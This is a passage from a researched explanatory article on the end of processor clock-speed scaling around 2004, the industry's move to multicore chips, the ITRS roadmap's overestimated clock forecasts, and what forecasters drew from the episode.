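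### The one-generation example at a fixed voltage

In the earlier example of one process generation, heat per unit of area doubles if the supply voltage stays the same and designers use the extra speed. The table below adds the case where they leave the clock speed unchanged.

| Change in one generation | Dennard's rules | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times faster | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
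| Transistors per unit area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Capacitance, C | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Supply voltage squared, V² | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency, f | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Power per unit area | 1.0 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

Even if designers give up all of the extra speed, heat per unit of area still rises by a factor of 1.4, because the same space holds twice as many transistors and each uses only 29 percent less power. The table leaves out leakage, which makes both cases worse.

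Horowitz and colleagues suggested three ways to deal with the remaining factor of 1.4. Designers could keep lowering the supply voltage slowly and accept slower transistors, leave more of the chip idle at any moment, or make the chip smaller. The National Research Council described the loss in terms of performance. Under Dennard's rules, a new generation offered nearly three times the computing for the same power, because it had twice as many transistors and each ran 1.4 times as fast. At a fixed voltage, the same power could run only half of the new chip at the higher speed, so computing increased by a factor of only 1.4.

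Designers had been exceeding Dennard's power budget since the 1980s without much trouble. If a chip's power doubles each generation, it might go from 12 watts to 25, then 50, then 100, and at each step a computer maker can fit a larger heat sink and a better fan. The next doubling, to 200 watts, exceeds the physical limit for air cooling, which the National Research Council puts at about 130 watts. Even approaching that limit, it says, requires massive heat sinks and local fans. The practical limit for an ordinary desktop computer was lower. CRN's *Intel Clears Up Tejas Confusion* reported in 2004 that a chip drawing around 100 watts was becoming difficult to cool with conventional heat sinks. Because power had grown exponentially for two decades, the industry used up its remaining cooling capacity in about one generation.

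### Prescott, Tejas and the 4-gigahertz chip

Intel was at that limit when it launched its first 90-nanometre Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, on 2 February 2004. The chip had 125 million transistors on 112 square millimetres, according to *Intel® Pentium® 4 Processor on 90nm Technology* (Singhal, 2004). Its pipeline had 31 stages, up from 20 in the original Pentium 4. Intel had designed it for much higher clock speeds, but the versions it announced ran at 2.8 to 3.4 gigahertz (Intel, 2004). On the same day, Intel introduced a 3.4-gigahertz Pentium 4 made with the older 130-nanometre process, at the same $417 price as the 3.4-gigahertz Prescott. Computers with the Prescott version at that speed weren't due until later in the quarter.

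Intel rated the 3.2- and 3.4-gigahertz Prescotts at 103 watts, a record according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's New Weapon*. A special gaming version of the older chip, with a much larger cache, had nearly the same rating at 3.4 gigahertz. The new process made the transistors smaller without making the processor faster or cooler.

Three months later, in May, Intel cancelled Prescott's planned successor, Tejas, and a related server chip, Jayhawk. InternetNews' *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips* reported that Intel had already reassigned the engineers working on them and planned to move most of its processors by 2005 to dual-core designs, which put two processors on one chip. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that this brought Intel's dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months.

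Intel's explanations did not agree. Bill Kircos, a spokesman, told IT World Canada that the cancellations had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties, and that bringing out the dual-core chips sooner made more business sense. But Paul Otellini, then Intel's president, said in CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* that "you just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W," and that without a "right-hand turn" in its plans the company would have hit a power wall. Otellini also denied that the 90-nanometre process had a power problem. *Intel's Menu Chocked with Dual-Core, Mobile Chips* (Singer, 2004) quotes an analyst who pointed out the contradiction. If Intel had to change its products because faster ones would use too much power, the analyst said, "I would call that a form of problem."

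Intel planned to sell a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 by the end of 2004, but in July it postponed the chip to early 2005, and on 14 October it cancelled the plan. The fastest Pentium 4 would run at 3.8 gigahertz for the foreseeable future, with a larger cache to improve performance, according to The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004). Intel's clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold since the 5-megahertz 8088 of 1979, as Gruener noted in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*.

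The last few hundred megahertz took a lot of extra power, as a rough calculation shows. Prescott was rated at 103 watts at 3.4 gigahertz. At 4 gigahertz it would use about 121 watts if the voltage could stay the same. But a chip usually needs more voltage to run faster, and if voltage had to rise in proportion to the clock speed, power would grow with the cube of the speed, to about 168 watts. The true figure was probably in between, and most of that range is above the National Research Council's limit for air cooling.

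Intel marketing manager Jeff Austin gave much the same explanation in Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*. "It was not that we couldn't get there," he said, but at some point performance and power consumption no longer scale well together. The article also mentions unnamed sources who blamed manufacturing problems.

### Barrett's "right-hand turn"

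Craig Barrett, Intel's chief executive, apologised for the cancellation in front of 4,000 people at an industry conference that October. He told the trade magazine eWeek at the conference that Intel called the change "the right-hand turn" internally (Gibson, *Intel's Barrett*, 2004). He said the whole world had been "blasting along in the gigahertz war", but chipmakers could not keep running more transistors faster because the transistors produced too much heat.

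Barrett expected Moore's law to continue. He said Intel would keep doubling the number of transistors on its chips and use them for multiple cores, security and other functions. It would base future chips on its most power-efficient designs, such as the Pentium M for laptops, and "leave the speed game on the side". Intel now planned to increase density without pursuing higher clock speeds, four years after its architecture chief had forecast 20 to 30 gigahertz for 2010.

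By then clock speed was also a poor guide to how fast a computer was. Tom's Hardware reported that the fastest processors from Intel's rival AMD, which ran at 2.4 and 2.6 gigahertz, were beating Intel's chips in many benchmarks. AMD's processors did more work in each cycle. Earlier in 2004 Intel had announced that it would stop marketing its processors by clock speed and give them model numbers instead.

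Performance growth had also slowed, though less than clock speed growth. AnandTech compared three generations of the Pentium 4 on a standard benchmark of whole-number programs. The score rose 108 percent in two years, from the 1.5-gigahertz chip to the 3.06-gigahertz chip, then 43 percent in more than two years, from the 3.06-gigahertz chip to the 3.8-gigahertz chip. In applications such as video encoding and 3D graphics, the later gain was about 20 to 45 percent.

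Writers date the end of clock scaling from 2003 to 2007, depending on whether they mean the slowdown or the stop. Sutter (2004), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, saw the curve of clock speeds bend at the beginning of 2003. Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) puts the plateau around 2005, while The Shape of Code dates it to 2007.

### Why two slower cores can beat one fast one

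As processors get faster, their power use rises more steeply than their performance. The National Research Council cites a comparison of Intel designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4 that factors out improvements in manufacturing. In that comparison, power use grew in proportion to performance^1.73. If both chips were made with the same manufacturing process, a Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as an i486 and use 23 times as much power, or nearly four times as much energy per instruction.

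That relationship also holds when power is reduced. If a designer replaces one core with two that each use half the power, each new core runs at about 67 percent of the original's speed. Together they do 1.34 times the work on the same power. The calculation ignores the overhead of connecting the cores, but it shows why chipmakers that had spare transistors but could not increase power chose this design. Horowitz and colleagues found an even steeper trade-off in individual circuits. For a simple 90-nanometre gate, a small increase in speed took about 60 times as much additional energy at a supply of 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

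IBM and Sun already had dual-core chips on the market, and Intel and AMD followed in 2005. Intel's first dual-core desktop chip, the Pentium D, kept the Pentium 4 design, which used a lot of power. Shimpi (2005) reported in *IDF Spring 2005* that Intel planned a pipeline of about 20 stages instead of 31 for its next design, solely to save power. Otellini expected more than half of all desktops and notebooks to be multicore in 2006.

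Intel did not go as far as using many small, simple cores, which would have made sense if power were the only concern. Shimpi reports that the company worried a competitor could gain an advantage with fewer, more powerful cores, which would run existing programs faster and be easier to program.

### What changed for programmers

A faster clock speeds up every step of a program. A second core helps only if the program has work that both cores can do at once. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, described the resulting limit in 1967. If a program can divide a fraction p of its work among n cores and must do the rest one step at a time, then

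speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 80 percent of a program's work can be divided among cores, the program runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 1.67, times as fast on two cores as on one. It runs 2.5 times as fast on four cores and 4 times as fast on sixteen. It can never run more than 5 times as fast, however many cores it uses, because the undivided 20 percent still takes as long as before.

The speedup that Amdahl's law allows over the old chip is smaller when each new core is slower than the old one. In the example above, each of the two cores ran at 67 percent of the original speed. A program that can divide half its work runs 1.33 times as fast on two of these cores as on one, but 1.33 × 0.67 is only 0.89, so it runs 11 percent slower than on the old chip. By these figures, a program has to divide about two-thirds of its work to match the old chip's speed.

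In 2004 most programs could not divide their work among several cores. Herb Sutter, a software engineer, explained the consequences in an essay that he posted online that December and published in print in March 2005. For thirty years, processors had improved through faster clocks, more work per cycle and larger caches. All three sped up existing programs without any effort from their programmers, which Sutter called the "free lunch". He expected the next gains to come from multiple cores, hyperthreading (Intel's name for running two streams of instructions on one core) and larger caches. Only the caches would help most existing software.

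Sutter wrote that even programs written for several cores would run slower on two 3-gigahertz cores than on one 6-gigahertz core, because the two cores have to coordinate their access to memory and often wait for each other. He thought many people would still notice an improvement from a dual-core chip, but mainly because the second core could run the spyware on their computers.

Otellini presented the same change as an opportunity. He told analysts in May 2004 that developers could give a whole core to the user interface, the firewall or graphics. This helps when a computer has several separate jobs to do, but does little for a single long calculation. One analyst told Tom's Hardware that office software could not use two cores at all. Ten years later, Erik DeBenedictis, a computer engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, said that most software still did not use multiple cores.

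### Physics, strategy or customers

Barrett and the National Research Council both blamed heat, and the physics of leakage supports them. Physics determined how much extra heat came with each increase in clock speed, but it did not set a maximum speed. Sutter noted that Intel was running faster samples in the laboratory with impractical amounts of cooling equipment, and ordinary 4-gigahertz processors were on sale by 2014. The outcome also depended on a processor's design. In October 2004 AMD still expected to keep raising the clock speed of its processors, which had started from a lower speed than Intel's.

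A second account is that the industry chose the change. In his 2014 interview with DeBenedictis, *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, Muehlhauser said he usually heard that chipmakers had realised multicore was the quickest way to keep performance rising. This fits Kircos's claim about business sense. When Intel dropped Tejas, the analyst Nathan Brookwood asked in R&D World whether dual-core technology had started to look better or the other path had started to look worse.

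The timing suggests that chipmakers chose multicore chips because continuing with single-core designs had become too expensive. Researchers had argued for multicore chips since the mid-1990s, according to the National Research Council, but few people paid attention while single processors were improving by more than 50 percent a year. Sun cancelled a single-core processor in favour of a multicore one, and Intel did the same a month later.

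DeBenedictis attributed the change mainly to customers. He said processors like the Pentium 4 had reached 4 gigahertz and more than 200 watts, and then "Customers rebelled and industry shifted to multicore." When Muehlhauser questioned this, DeBenedictis accepted that the industry's version was also true. He cited the roadmap, whose 2003 and 2005 editions still projected much faster clocks, as evidence that the industry had told customers to expect speed and that customers had been the first to insist on a power limit.

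Some large customers already cared about power in 2002. That year Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, told chip designers that low power mattered more to Google than speed, because data centres can use as much electricity as a city. Markoff and Lohr (2002) reported in *Intel's Huge Bet Turns Iffy* that Google would not consider Intel's 130-watt Itanium 2 server chip.

The evidence for a wider rebellion among buyers is weak. Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 before anyone could buy it, and Prescott's power rating was about half of DeBenedictis's 200-watt figure. The roadmap shows only what the industry was promising, so it isn't evidence of what buyers refused. Intel's results show little sign of a revolt either. InternetNews' *Intel's Shifting Silicon* reported in 2004 that the company was having some of its best sales in several years, although strong demand for memory chips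 accounted for much of the recent growth.

Customers probably influenced where the power limit was. Buyers willing to accept a louder, more expensive computer could have had a somewhat faster chip, and Otellini's remark about 150 watts reflected what people would buy as well as what engineers could cool. But a higher limit would not have delayed the change for long. At a fixed voltage, with clock speeds rising by a factor of 1.4 per generation, the power used by a chip of the same size doubles every two or three years, so raising the limit from 100 watts to 200 would have given Intel one more generation.

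## How the industry roadmap was corrected, 2005 to 2013

Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in October 2004. The next full edition of the industry's roadmap, the ITRS, came out in 2005 and still projected that processors would run at 9 gigahertz in 2007 and 28 gigahertz in 2014. The 2007 edition lowered those figures, but they were still too high.

In his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, DeBenedictis, who had joined the roadmap's work in 2005, compared its clock speed projections with the actual speed. He took the actual speed to be 4.0 gigahertz, based on the price-comparison website Pricewatch. He concluded that the 2003 and 2005 editions had overstated clock speed about sevenfold and the 2007 edition about twofold. The table below gives the roadmap's figures in gigahertz by target year, and adds the 2001 edition. The actual figure for 2005 is the speed of the fastest Pentium 4.

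| | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 edition | 5.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 19.3 | – | – |
| 2003 edition | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 23.0 | – | 33.4 |
| 2005 edition | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 23.0 | 28.4 | 33.4 |
| 2007 edition | – | 4.7 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Actual | 3.8 | – | – | – | 4.0 | – |

DeBenedictis's sevenfold error comes directly from the 2005 edition. The 2003 edition had no column for 2014, but its figures for 2013 and 2015 are consistent with about 28 gigahertz in that year.

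Slides by Zeitzoff, a member of the roadmap's device group, show that the 2003 and 2005 editions give the same clock speed for every year they share. The 1,288 experts who revised the roadmap in 2005 kept a clock projection that was made before Intel changed course and was higher than the one from 2001.

The roadmap calls this row the "on-chip local clock", meaning the speed within a small region of the chip. Signals that cross the whole chip can be slower, so the figure is not exactly comparable to advertised processor speeds. But this difference is unlikely to explain much of a sevenfold error, since the roadmap's chapter on processors treats the figure as the speed of the global clock.

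### How the 2005 edition reached 28 gigahertz

The roadmap's authors calculated clock speed from a simple model. If a clock cycle has to fit n gate delays, each lasting a time d, then

clock speed = 1 / (n × d).

In a note, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (2005) fixes n at 12 from 2007 onward and lets d fall by 14.7 percent a year, the device group's figure for transistor improvement. Clock speed then rises by 17.2 percent a year, because 1 / (1 − 0.147) is about 1.172, and reaches 73 gigahertz in 2020.

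Between 2005 and 2007 the projected clock rises even faster, by 78 percent in two years. Transistors improving at 17 percent a year account for about half of that. Shortening the cycle from about 16 gate delays to 12 would account for the rest. That requires a deeper pipeline, but Intel was planning a shorter one for its next design.

The authors knew that deeper pipelines could not keep raising the clock. The roadmap's chapter on processors, *System Drivers* (2005), gives four reasons:

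- Circuits can't generate clean clock pulses less than about 6 to 8 gate delays apart.
- Storing results between stages takes up a growing share of each cycle.
- Affordable packaging can't remove the heat from very deep pipelines.
- Designers would have to spend their ingenuity on making up for slow wires.

The chapter concluded that after the 90-nanometre generation, clock speeds would "advance only with device performance".

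The list therefore included heat, but only as a reason not to deepen the pipeline. In the model, designers could still turn every improvement in transistor speed into a faster clock. With the supply voltage nearly fixed, a faster clock produces more heat even if the pipeline stays the same.

Zeitzoff's slides, which draw on the 2003 edition and preliminary data for the 2005 one, suggest that the roadmap's forecasters had already accepted that voltage would fall slowly. The 2001 edition forecast 0.5 volts for 2013, while the slides show 0.9. Raising the voltage forecast without lowering the clock forecast made the power problem worse. The same circuit would use nearly four times as much switching power at 0.9 volts and 23 gigahertz as at 0.5 volts and 19.3 gigahertz.

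By a rough calculation, the 2005 projections implied that a processor's switching power would rise about 6.6-fold by 2013, taking a 100-watt chip to 660 watts before counting leakage. The ITRS assumed that processors would stay the same size while their transistor count doubled every three years, so a 2013 chip would have about 6.3 times as many transistors as a 2005 one. Features would shrink from 90 to 32 nanometres, dividing each transistor's capacitance by about 2.8. On Zeitzoff's figures, the square of the supply voltage would fall to 0.67 of its 2005 value, while the clock speed would rise 4.4-fold. Combining these factors gives 6.3 / 2.8 × 0.67 × 4.4, or about 6.6.

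### The corrections of 2007 and after

By December 2006, engineers were discussing the end of clock growth as a fact. In slides from that month, Naffziger (2006) wrote that the "amazing frequency increases of the past decade have leveled off" and named power limits as a cause.

A year later, in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007), the design group cut the projected growth of clock speed from 17 percent a year to about 8. According to a note, the group did so because of the recent slowdown and the need to keep chips within 200 watts. The 2007 chapter on processors listed maximum power as a limit on clock speed for the first time. According to the chapter, processors had settled at about 120 watts because of the cost of packaging and cooling.

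The new clock speed projection for 2014 was 3.6 times lower than the old one. Slower projected growth accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The remaining factor of 2, more than half of the correction, comes from lowering the 2007 starting point from 9.3 gigahertz to 4.7 to reflect actual clock speeds.

The 2007 figures also imply more power than the roadmap allows, though the excess is smaller. Between 2007 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size rises fivefold, capacitance falls by a factor of 2.4, V² falls to 0.67 of its earlier value and the clock rises 1.7-fold. Together, these changes would make switching power about 2.3 times as high, but the roadmap's power limit rises only from 189 to 198 watts. Switching off idle circuits could save some power, but the roadmap already assumed aggressive use of such techniques. The excess power may be why the 2007 projection was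 still twice the actual speed.

The device group kept its target of 17 percent annual growth in transistor speed. Its chapter, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Process Integration, Devices, and Structures* (2007), warned that leakage power would be hard to control while meeting such aggressive targets. The roadmap now had separate growth rates for transistor speed and clock speed, although in 2005 it had projected that they would rise together.

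The roadmap's definition of progress changed too. A table at the front of each edition lists the trends that smaller features make possible, with an example of each. In 2005 the example for "Speed" was the microprocessor's clock rate in gigahertz, and in 2007 it was "Microprocessor throughput", which rises when a chip has more cores. DeBenedictis told Muehlhauser that Moore's law is a marketing phrase, which the industry similarly redefines "as needed" to keep it true.

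Later editions cut the projected growth rate for clock speed again, to about 4 percent a year in 2011, according to a commenter on *Model Combination and Adjustment*. The roadmap had also changed how it measured clock speed by then, so the later figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Even 4 percent was high for desktop processors, which went from 3.8 gigahertz in 2005 to 4.0 in 2014, or about half a percent a year.

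By 2013 the roadmap's density projections needed correcting as well. In *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, Chan, Kahng and colleagues compared the roadmap's models with detailed analyses of real chips and found that density had increased only about 1.6 times per generation since 2008, instead of doubling. They also found that the industry's power problem was 20 percent worse than the 2011 edition had predicted.

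The 2005 edition moderately overestimated chip density for 2013 and overestimated clock speed by far more. It predicted that half the distance from one wire to the next would be 32 nanometres, while the 2013 edition gave 40. The smaller figure would have allowed about 1.6 times as many transistors in the same area. The 2005 edition also predicted a clock speed for 2013 that was nearly six times what processors reached in 2014.

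### Did anyone predict it?

In 2013 Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He asked a researcher to find out whether the chip industry had foreseen the end of clock scaling. The researcher, who used the name sebnickel, posted the findings in the comments on *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser's essay on forecasting.

Sebnickel found that engineers had understood leakage well before it became critical, and that their dates for it were "quite accurate". Davari and colleagues concluded in their 1995 scaling guide that leakage would stay fairly manageable until 2004. According to both the 1995 and 2003 editions of a standard textbook on digital circuits, power was becoming the dominant concern, and this time no new technology seemed ready to relieve it.

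The 1995 date is weaker evidence than it looks, because the guide covered only the years up to 2004. It described leakage as manageable throughout that period, but did not predict that trouble would start in 2005.

The roadmap and other sources had warned that scaling might hit a wall between 2003 and 2005, but sebnickel had "seen no examples of anybody predicting that it would". The search was incomplete, because sebnickel could not get the 1994, 1997 and 1999 editions of the roadmap, and Muehlhauser then paused the project.

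Agarwal and colleagues are at least a partial counterexample. In 2000, four years before Intel gave up on the historical rate of growth, they wrote that it would not last, though they blamed wires instead of heat. The slowest of the three clock speeds they considered for 2014 was 5.0 gigahertz, closer to the actual 4.0 than any of the roadmap's projections, including one made seven years later. But the fastest was 13.5 gigahertz, so their range was wide.

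Sebnickel also emailed people in the industry to ask whether roadmap editions before 2007 had failed to predict the breakdown, or whether their authors had simply set ambitious targets until they had to give them up. Most replies explained the physics, and only Robert Dennard addressed the question. He said he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", but added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." His example was Texas Instruments, which he thought had quit too early.

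Sebnickel took this as a point about payoffs. A chipmaker that prepares for continued scaling and is wrong wastes some research money, while one that stops preparing and is wrong may lose its business. It can therefore be sensible to plan for an outcome that is not the most likely. But Dennard's answer was about Moore's law, and density did keep rising, whereas a company that bet against faster clocks in 2005 would have been right.

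### Targets or forecasts

The best defence of the roadmap is that its numbers were targets. The 2005 ITRS describes itself as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. Its example is 450-millimetre silicon wafers, which it scheduled for 2012 partly to make its working groups start on the technical problems. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reports that in July 2005 Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap's committee, called the new edition's proposals "significantly more aggressive" on several measures of scaling.

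But the foreword to the same edition, like the 2001 foreword, presents the document as a prediction. The introduction also says that when manufacturers already know how to meet a target, readers can reasonably use it as a guide to forecasting.

Suppliers had good reason to treat the numbers as deadlines, because they needed to have products ready when chipmakers wanted them. Makers of equipment and materials accounted for 263 of the 1,288 contributors in 2005. The roadmap based its requirements for transistors, wiring and test equipment on the clock figure, so an overstated figure could lead suppliers to work on things that processor makers would not need. The introduction also warns readers never to use the targets as a basis for legal claims in commercial disputes, which suggests that its writers worried some companies would treat them as commitments.

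There is less evidence about customers, and it comes mainly from DeBenedictis's remark to Muehlhauser that the industry had told them to expect faster clocks. DeBenedictis had helped lead a supercomputer project at Sandia, so his remark shows how one well-informed customer, looking back from 2014, remembered reading the tables. AI forecasters read them in much the same way. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's essay, a commenter, apparently Muehlhauser himself, calls the roadmaps the standard forecasts in their field and compares them to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

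The defence works fairly well for the 2001 edition, which came out while clock speeds were still rising quickly and a target of 19 gigahertz might have encouraged useful research. It works poorly for the 2005 edition, which gave 5.2 gigahertz for 2005 itself, when the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8. A number for the current year can't be a long-term goal. Intel was also no longer trying to reach the 9.3 gigahertz listed for 2007, since its chief executive had said in 2004 that it would stop competing on clock speed.

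In 2007 the industry roadmap lowered its clock figures because clocks had slowed, but kept its goal for transistor speed. It treated the clock figures as a forecast and transistor speed as a target.

### What AI forecasters learned from it

Muehlhauser's essay compares two ways of making predictions. A forecaster taking an "inside view" reasons from how something works, while one taking an "outside view" ignores those details and assumes that the thing will behave like similar cases in the past.

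Muehlhauser's example of an inside view is someone who sees that energy per computation is falling more slowly than computations per second are rising, and concludes that processor speed growth will run into heat problems around 2005. His example of an outside view is someone who expects speed to keep growing because it has grown for decades through several changes of technology. Growth stopped in 2004 for the reasons in the first example, so Muehlhauser counted the episode as a success for the inside view. He thought this kind of reasoning from mechanism works best when people understand the causes well and have few similar cases to compare.

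A reader objected that this sounded like hindsight, and would count it as a success only if nearly all the experts who reasoned from mechanism had predicted the breakdown and had not wrongly predicted it before. Other commenters disagreed about what people had expected at the time. One software developer remembered no general expectation that speed would stall. Another said it had been obvious that clocks would stop somewhere below 10 gigahertz, because light travels only 15 centimetres in one cycle of a 2-gigahertz chip. That limit is roughly correct, but heat stopped clock speeds from rising before the speed of light could.

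Judging by the record of forecasts, the episode does not meet the reader's first condition. The experts who wrote the roadmap reasoned from mechanism. Their model multiplied the delay of a transistor by the number of delays in a cycle, and it was wrong because it left out power. Gelsinger understood the power problem and still forecast clock speeds of 20 to 30 gigahertz for 2010. Knowing the mechanism helped only if forecasters included the constraint that turned out to matter and adjusted their forecasts for it.

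The mechanism still gave a better forecast than simply extrapolating the long-run trend. If clock speeds had kept doubling every two years from 1.5 gigahertz in 2000, they would have reached 192 gigahertz in 2014. That is 48 times the actual figure, while the 2005 roadmap was wrong by a factor of 7.

But extrapolating mainly from the last few years would have done better than either. The Pentium 4's clock speed rose 25 percent in the two and a half years before mid-2005. Continuing at that rate gives about 8.5 gigahertz in 2014, close to the roadmap's projection after its model included power. A forecaster in 2005 could have made this estimate without knowing anything about transistors, and it would have beaten the 2005 roadmap by a wide margin. However, it is hard to know at the time whether a recent slowdown is a pause or a new trend.

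Muehlhauser's advice was more cautious than his example. He recommended combining several outside views, weighting each by how relevant it seems, and then adjusting the result based on knowledge of the mechanism. He also wanted people to stop saying "the outside view", because the phrase hides the choice of which past cases to use. In 2005, for example, forecasts based on the previous thirty years and the previous three differed by a factor of more than 20.

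The futurist Ray Kurzweil is best known for forecasts based on long-run computing trends, mainly in computation per dollar. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected personal computers to match the processing power of a human brain by around 2020. The end of clock scaling did not refute such forecasts, because a chip with more cores can do more computation for the same price. DeBenedictis pointed out that chipmakers could run a benchmark on one core of an n-core processor and multiply the result by n. Muehlhauser told him that computations per dollar had stayed on trend until at least early 2011, about seven years after clock speeds stalled.

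## What kept improving after the split, 2006 to 2026

After 2004, computers kept improving at their old pace by some measures but not others. At least five quantities that people had treated as one trend have since grown at different rates: transistor density, single-thread speed (how fast one core runs a program that it can't share with other cores), total throughput (the work all of a machine's cores do together), computation per joule of energy, and computation per dollar.

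### Five measures in place of one

Transistor density kept growing at nearly the same rate. Intel's 4004 had about 190 transistors per square millimetre in 1971, and Prescott had 1.1 million in 2004. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre. The comparison is rough because the three chips are of different kinds, but the growth since 2004 agrees with the 1.6-fold gain per generation that Chan and colleagues found, if a generation lasts two years.

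Single-thread speed slowed the most. Neil Thompson's *Moore's Law goes Multicore* reproduces a chart by John Hennessy and David Patterson of scores on SPEC, a suite of benchmark programs. It shows performance growing by 52 percent a year from the mid-1980s to about 2003, then by 22 percent a year. A later edition of Hennessy and Patterson's standard textbook on processor design puts growth at 12 percent a year from 2011 to 2015 and 3.5 percent from 2015 to 2018.

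Progress in the largest machines slowed later. Supercomputers had divided their work among many processors long before 2004, so they could grow by adding more. Jonathan Koomey reports in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* that the speed of the top machines doubled every year until 2013 and every 2.3 years after that.

Prices are the hardest to compare before and after the split, partly because many buyers moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips (GPUs), which have thousands of simple cores. In a 2017 paper, the economist Kenneth Flamm found that price declines had slowed for memory chips, custom chips and Intel processors, though some evidence on Intel's prices pointed the other way. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that computation per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

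The table gives all five growth rates as doubling times.

| Measure | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density (the three chips above) | 2.6 years, 1971–2004 | 2.8 years, 2004–2022 | 98 million per mm², 2022 |
| Single-thread speed (SPEC) | 1.7 years, to 2003 | 3.5 years from 2003, about 20 years from 2015 | 3.5 percent a year, to 2018 |
| Throughput (top supercomputers) | 1 year, 2002–2013 | 2.3 years, from 2013 | 1.2 quintillion operations a second, 2023 |
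| Computation per joule (computers at full load) | 1.6 years, to 2000 | 2.6 years, from 2000 | 65 billion operations per joule, best supercomputer, 2023 |
| Computation per dollar (machine-learning GPUs) | no comparable series | 2.1 years | up 49 percent a year, AI chips, 2023–2025 |

### Transistors that have to stay off

Without Dennard scaling, each denser generation of chips needs more power, and a designer who can't supply it has to leave part of the chip powered off. Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, a computer architect, calls that part "dark silicon" in MIRI's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013).

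Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, estimated how large this part would become. They used the power, area and speed of real processors to fit curves for the minimum power and the minimum area a core needs to reach a given speed, then scaled the curves to future manufacturing processes. One scenario used the ITRS roadmap, in which each new process raises clock speed by 31 percent and cuts a core's power by 35 percent. In a conservative scenario, based on Borkar's predictions, the figures were 6 percent and 23 percent.

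The third step was to fill a chip with cores. The researchers allowed 111 square millimetres and 125 watts, the budget of four cores in an Intel processor of the time, so that

number of cores = the smaller of (area budget / area per core) and (power budget / power per core).

One of their examples shows how the limit moves from area to power. At 45 nanometres, a core from an Intel laptop chip takes up 22.3 square millimetres and uses 15.6 watts. The area budget allows about five cores and the power budget eight, so no area has to stay dark, or unpowered. At 8 nanometres, on the roadmap's figures, the core shrinks to 0.71 square millimetres and uses 1.9 watts. The area budget then allows 156 cores but the power budget only 67, which leaves 57 percent of the area dark. On the conservative figures, the power budget allows about 36 cores, and 77 percent of the area stays dark.

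The full model searched for the best mix of cores for each of twelve parallel programs, using Amdahl's law and estimates of memory delays. With the roadmap's figures, 21 percent of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. By 2024 the average program would run 7.9 times as fast, compared with 32 times after five doublings. In the conservative scenario, the best average speedup was 3.7 times.

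The roadmap scenario assumed clock speeds would rise 3.85-fold by 2024, which would have taken the laptop chip from 3.06 to 11.8 gigahertz. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues called these projections "much too optimistic" three years after the roadmap cut its clock forecasts.

Power explains only part of the shortfall. With practically unlimited power, eight of the twelve programs still ran no more than ten times as fast, because they couldn't keep more cores busy. Some of the silicon counted as dark in the model is therefore idle for lack of parallel work. A ray-tracing program, which computes each point of an image separately, could use 4,864 cores and left only 8 percent of the chip dark.

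Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar objected in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011) that powering cores down was unnecessary and wasted performance. One alternative, which AI chips use, is to run more cores at a lower clock speed. The H100 runs at under 2 gigahertz, about half the clock speed of the last Pentium 4s.

Chipmakers also abandoned the fixed power budget. Epoch AI lists the H100 at 700 watts and its predecessor, the A100, at 400. The H100's 700 watts come to 0.86 watts per square millimetre of chip, though some of that power goes to separate memory chips. This is slightly less than the 0.92 watts per square millimetre of Prescott, the chip that ended Intel's pursuit of clock speed. But the H100 is seven times as large as Prescott and sits in a data centre with industrial cooling.

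Phone makers made use of dark silicon by giving processors separate circuits for video, photographs and neural networks, most of which are off at any moment. Each circuit uses far less energy for its job than a general-purpose core would.

### Koomey's trend and its slowdown

In 2011 Koomey and three colleagues reported that the computations a computer could do per kilowatt-hour at full load had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s. People began to call this Koomey's law. Koomey later went back to the same data and found that progress had slowed after 2000, as he describes in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*. The slowdown didn't show in the single trend line over six decades, so people named the law about ten years after the rate it describes had ended.

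Koomey and AMD's Samuel Naffziger reported in a 2016 article for Electronic Design that efficiency had doubled every 1.6 years until 2000 and about every 2.6 years since. Efficiency grows about 76-fold in a decade at the first rate and about 14-fold at the second. Supply voltages stopped falling around the time of this slowdown.

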